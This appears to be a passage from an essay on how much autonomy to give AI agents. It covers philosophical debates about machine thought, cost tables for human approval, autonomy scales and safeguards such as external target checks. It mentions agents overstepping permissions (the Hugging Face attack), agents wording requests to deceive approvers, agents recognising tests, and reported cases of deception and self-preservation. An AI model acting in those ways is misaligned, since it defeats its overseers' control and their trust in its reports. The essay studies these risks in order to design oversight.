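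*The Start Button Problem* (2025) shows that accepting the blame may achieve little. It describes a hypothetical car factory that is automated except that a person has to press a button to start each production cycle. It seems reasonable to hold that person responsible for the cars if the cycle goes normally, but if the robots adapt in a way she could neither foresee nor control and somebody gets hurt, holding her entirely responsible may be too much. An engineer who approves an AI's plan and then doesn't monitor it is in much the same position.

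Pamuk mainly objects that people often lack judgment too, as Smith admits. An engineer approving her sixtieth deletion of the day may not be thinking about any server. To defend keeping her in the process, we would need to know how often people use their judgment well, what happens when they don't, and whether those results are worse than an AI system's. Pamuk expects that we would sometimes do better without the person, even for decisions that appear to need judgment. She thinks we should choose which tasks to hand over based on the likelihood and consequences of a mistake.

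She also points out that Smith gives no way to tell which tasks need judgment, and suggests that political decisions do, while purely technical ones don't. This distinction could help with some choices, such as how long to keep customers' records, which is partly political because it affects people with different interests, while finding files older than ninety days is technical. But deleting old files from a test server is almost purely technical, and in the server example it destroyed the customers' records. An operator would do better to ask which steps are irreversible.

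Pamuk admits that weighing errors against consequences may be a sign of the thinking Smith feared. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes Smith's worry that people who are too impressed by reckoning will come to expect it from human thought too. An approval process could have this effect if the engineer's whole job is to compare two server names and click a button. She is then reckoning as well, and a short program would do it more reliably. Pamuk's criticism therefore seems right about who should approve a step, but it does not refute Smith's demand that somebody be accountable.

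### No motives, no danger

Searle also denied that machines have real thoughts, but he drew a much more relaxed conclusion. His essay *What Your Computer Can't Know* appeared in the 9 October 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books. In it he reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that machines much more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes Searle's reply that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies risks from advanced AI.)

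Searle accepts that a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone they recognise as human, and that the right behaviour is enough for flying planes or winning at chess. But he argues that a fear of malicious machines makes sense only if their malice is real, and that malice can't be real without consciousness. He concludes that we needn't fear computers setting out to destroy us on their own.

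Even if machines have no motives, this conclusion doesn't follow. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated decisions in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million, though nobody supposes the code meant any harm. Searle could reply that this was a human mistake, and that he was talking only about machines acting by themselves. But Bostrom's warning, which Searle was criticising, doesn't depend on malice either. Bostrom says in a footnote that he makes no assumption about whether a machine could have "true intentionality", since this seems irrelevant to his concerns.

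The AI researcher Stuart Russell explains that a system can cause harm by competently pursuing a goal that leaves out something people value. If the goal depends on only some of the things the system can change, the system will often push the others to extremes. For example, if an engineer tells an agent to free as much disk space as possible, the best plan by that standard is to delete every backup, because backups take up space and the goal doesn't mention them.

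In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström accepts the Chinese room argument for the sake of discussion but still rejects Searle's conclusion that it rules out an uprising. He uses "z-desire" (the "z" is for "zombie") for whatever functions in a machine as a desire does in a person. A chess program that adjusts its own settings by playing against itself may acquire a z-desire to put both its rooks on the c-file, although no programmer told it to. Its opponent faces the same moves whether or not the desire is real. Häggström argues that a much more capable machine could similarly acquire a z-desire to get rid of people.

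Chalmers similarly argues, in a passage quoted in *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022), that if we measure intelligence purely by behaviour, machines that produce apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they are conscious. Hibbard (2014) says in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour.

These replies defeat Searle's argument, but they don't show that capable machines will acquire dangerous goals. Steven Pinker objects that being smart is different from wanting something, so a very intelligent machine needn't want power. MIRI answers, following Bostrom, that a machine with almost any goal would often have reason to acquire resources and remove threats to itself. How far this applies to actual agents depends on how they behave, which we can't learn from Searle's argument.

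Searle's premise that machines have no motives arguably supports more caution, because it means they have no good motives either. When an agent writes that it will be very careful with customer data, an operator who agrees with Searle should give that statement little or no weight.

### What a good record covers

On a more practical view, an operator should ignore these disputes and look at how often the agent has succeeded. This view follows naturally from interpretationism, and Pamuk's emphasis on error rates also supports it. To apply it, the operator has to weigh the burden of asking a person against the loss that asking would prevent.

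Suppose an agent deletes old files for a company, and each request for approval takes $4 worth of an engineer's time. Deleting files on the wrong server costs $50,000. In familiar cases, where the settings file is correct, the agent does this once in 100,000 jobs. In unfamiliar cases, it does so once in 100. The engineer catches 80% of these mistakes if the agent asks her first. Approval is then worth its cost when

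r × L × [(1 − s)p + sq] > c

where r is the share of mistakes she catches, L the loss from each mistake, p and q the chances of a mistake in familiar and unfamiliar cases, s the share of cases that are unfamiliar, and c the cost of asking. Only s varies in this table:

| Share of unfamiliar cases | Expected loss per job without approval | Loss that approval prevents | Worth $4? |
|---|---|---|---|
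| 0% | $0.50 | $0.40 | No |
| 0.1% | $1.00 | $0.80 | No |
| 0.5% | $3.00 | $2.40 | No |
| 1% | $5.50 | $4.40 | Yes |
| 5% | $25.48 | $20.38 | Yes |

The answer changes when about 0.9% of cases are unfamiliar. An operator could easily miss a rise in that share from 0.1% to 1%, for example after the company bought a competitor and took over its servers.

A good record is less informative than it looks. With these figures, approval stops being worth $4 once the overall chance of a mistake falls below 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the chance is that low, the operator would need about 30,000 jobs without a mistake, and those jobs would have to be a fair sample of future ones. Even that record, like the earlier one of 300 clean-up jobs, would provide no evidence about q if the settings file had always been correct, and the figure of 1 in 100 would be a guess.

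Evidence about what the agent represents can improve that guess, because the agent's perfect record is compatible with either of two findings. Researchers might find an internal state that tracks which server the agent has reached, show that the agent relies on it, and estimate that the agent makes a mistake in only one in 1,000 unfamiliar cases. The operator could then do without approval until about 9% of cases were unfamiliar. Researchers might instead find that the agent represents the two servers in the same way because both accept the same commands. If it then deleted the wrong files in half of unfamiliar cases, approval would be worthwhile even if only one case in 5,500 was unfamiliar.

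Someone who cares only about success can accept this, since the evidence matters only because it helps to predict success. She doesn't need to decide whether the state is about a server. But the orbit and taxi networks predicted well on ordinary cases and failed on new ones, so she can't treat the inside of the system as irrelevant. She also can't rely on internal evidence alone, because a network with a good map may still lose track of its position in rare situations. The operator should also set up unfamiliar cases on copies where mistakes do no harm, and count the mistakes.

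The best policy would be for the agent to ask only in unfamiliar cases. Over 10,000 jobs, 1% of them unfamiliar, the expected costs would be:

| Policy | Cost of approvals | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | $0 | $54,950 | $54,950 |
| Always ask | $40,000 | $10,990 | $50,990 |
| Ask only in unfamiliar cases | $400 | $14,950 | $15,350 |

This policy saves a lot, but something has to recognise unfamiliar cases, which the agent in the server example failed to do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) count knowing when to seek approval among the open problems for developers. They also worry that users will stop paying attention and approve whatever the agent proposes. If an engineer who saw 10,000 nearly identical requests caught only 10% of the mistakes, always asking would cost about $89,000, much more than never asking.

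All these figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out two important things. A car rental firm's customers also lose out when their bookings disappear, so an operator who counts only her own company's losses will ask for approval too rarely. Adding up expected losses also treats a small chance of ruin like a modest regular expense, but a company that couldn't survive losing its records has good reason to pay more than the amount the formula gives.

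### When understanding calls for tighter limits

So far, evidence that an agent keeps track of its situation has counted in favour of letting it do more, but it can also be a reason to let it do less. An agent that can tell which server it is on may also be able to tell whether anyone is watching, what the logs record, and which other credentials would give it access it has been refused. An agent that understood none of this could cause a disaster only by accident.

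The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, since the agents recognised that they had no permission and carried on. But understanding makes an agent better at pursuing whatever aims it has, including respecting the operator's limits, and doesn't by itself make those aims bad. So the case for tighter limits depends on how much the operator knows about the agent's aims. An agent that understands its situation well may also recognise tests, which makes its good behaviour in them weaker evidence of its aims.

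The 80% figure for the engineer's success assumed that the agent's mistakes were honest. An agent with the goal of getting its request approved could use information about what she checks to word the request so that she noticed nothing wrong. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that such an agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. The more capable the agent, the less its operator should rely on the agent's own description of its plan.

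*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, points to experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals that no operator had given them, such as self-preservation. Bengio's team proposes instead to develop "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world but not act in it. It could help researchers and serve as a guardrail on agents that other people build anyway. In the server example, the guardrail might estimate the chance that a deletion would destroy customers' records and block the command if the chance was too high.

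The proposal fits the point that a system can model the world accurately and still have the wrong goal. It also fits Richens and colleagues' theorem, which shows that a sufficiently capable agent must have a world model but leaves open whether anything with a world model must be an agent. But a system that takes no actions can still affect the world through people who follow its advice. If an operator has a program carry out whatever the system recommends, the system and the program together amount to an agent, so someone still has to control what the system's answers can trigger.

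A guardrail can also share the agent's mistake. If it received the same false prompt as Mythos 5, it might also classify publishing the code as harmless. To catch the error, it would need its own source of information about the machines involved. Teleosemantics also suggests that if training rewarded the guardrail for assessments that judges found convincing, its states might track what sounds safe rather than what is safe. Developers could reduce this risk by training it on plans that looked safe to the judges but turned out badly.

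### Two ways to grade autonomy

Operators can usually give an AI agent partial autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Of two recent five-level scales for AI agents, one by Feng and colleagues grades an agent by what its user does, and the other, from *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), grades it by how much of the program's operation the AI model controls.

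| Level | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | What the model controls (Mitchell and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Second | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | Which of two paths the program takes |
| Third | Consultant: gives advice while the agent leads | Which tool to use, and with what inputs |
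| Fourth | Approver: deals with obstacles and signs off on consequential steps | Which steps to take, and when to stop |
| Highest | Observer: can only watch or switch the agent off | The code itself, which the model writes and runs |

The levels of the two scales don't correspond. A coding agent that writes and runs its own programs could be at or near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but only at the fourth level of Feng and colleagues' if it asks before every consequential step. A program that moves files around using three fixed tools, with nobody able to intervene, would be at the fourth level of Mitchell's scale and the highest level of Feng's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but whether that is true depends heavily on the scale used.

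Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency even if it runs unsupervised. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between how independently a system may act and which actions it may take part in. Requiring an agent to ask before deleting anything limits its independence, while giving it a password that works only on the test server limits what it can do. The restricted password would protect the live server even if the agent never asked.

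Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should not build agents at the highest level of autonomy on their scale, which they define as able to write and run code beyond predefined constraints. They find that risks to people increase with autonomy, and see no clear benefit in giving up all human control. They also doubt that AI agents have the mental states that philosophers usually associate with agency, but their argument about risk doesn't depend on this. Feng and colleagues say full autonomy might make sense when the material is so complex that human intervention makes the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment. The incidents of 2026 weaken the second case, because the environments were less closed than people thought.

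Mitchell and colleagues' best example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is good evidence for keeping people involved, but the comparison mattered as much as the people, because an officer who saw only the faulty display would have had no better information than the computer.

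Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. Developers would have to renew the certificate if they gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment. This is a sensible way to handle unfamiliar cases, but it depends on somebody noticing that the environment has changed. For example, a wrong address in a settings file can put the agent in a new environment while everyone involved believes it is still in the old one.

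"Assisted evaluation" is a proposed way to measure autonomy. Testers let the agent attempt a task alone, then add more and more human help until it succeeds often enough, and they grade it by the level of help it needs. An operator can use the grade to see how much help the agent needs on those tasks, but an agent that always finishes the job and never checks where it is could also get a high grade. The tests would have to include tasks in which the agent should stop.

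### Checks that every position supports

Some safeguards make sense whichever account of thought is right. The most important is to confirm the target immediately before any irreversible step. A separate program should get the server's identity from the server itself and compare it with the target in the engineer's instruction. It shouldn't take the address from the settings file that the agent used, because a mistake in that file would cause the same error in both. The program should also control whether the deletion goes ahead, so that an agent can't continue after detecting that it has the wrong server.

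This check is necessary on every account of thought. It requires no understanding, so Searle has no objection to it. On the other accounts, an agent can be connected to the wrong machine even if its words refer, its states have the right function and its past behaviour has been good. Even a thinker with what Smith calls judgment can be mistaken. Those who worry about agents that understand too much have a further reason to put the check outside the agent.

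Operators can also reduce the damage when a check fails. An agent could move old files to a holding area for a week instead of deleting them immediately. The company could keep backups that the agent's credentials can't reach. If the server doesn't match its description in the instruction, the job should stop, and the engineer should see the server's name and latest bookings, not just the agent's account of them. When tools, models or servers change, the operator should reinstate any approval requirements it had dropped.

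Beyond these precautions, the positions differ over what would justify letting an agent do more by itself:

| Position | What would justify fewer approvals |
|---|---|
| Computers have no thoughts about anything (Searle) | Low error rates and safeguards that work in tests |
| Words refer because of their history | Nothing about the words, only evidence that they lead to the intended machine |
| Content depends on function | Training and tests in which the instruction and the machine sometimes disagreed |
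| Beliefs are whatever best explains behaviour | Stable behaviour when the wording, the evidence and the stakes change |
| Thinking requires commitment (Haugeland and Smith) | Checking that nobody asked for, even when the result could end the task |

One set of trials on harmless copies of the two servers could provide most of this evidence, so an operator doesn't have to choose one row. If the agent investigated and stopped whenever the address was wrong, she might let it delete files on the test server without asking her, but she would still have no reason to give it a password for the live one.
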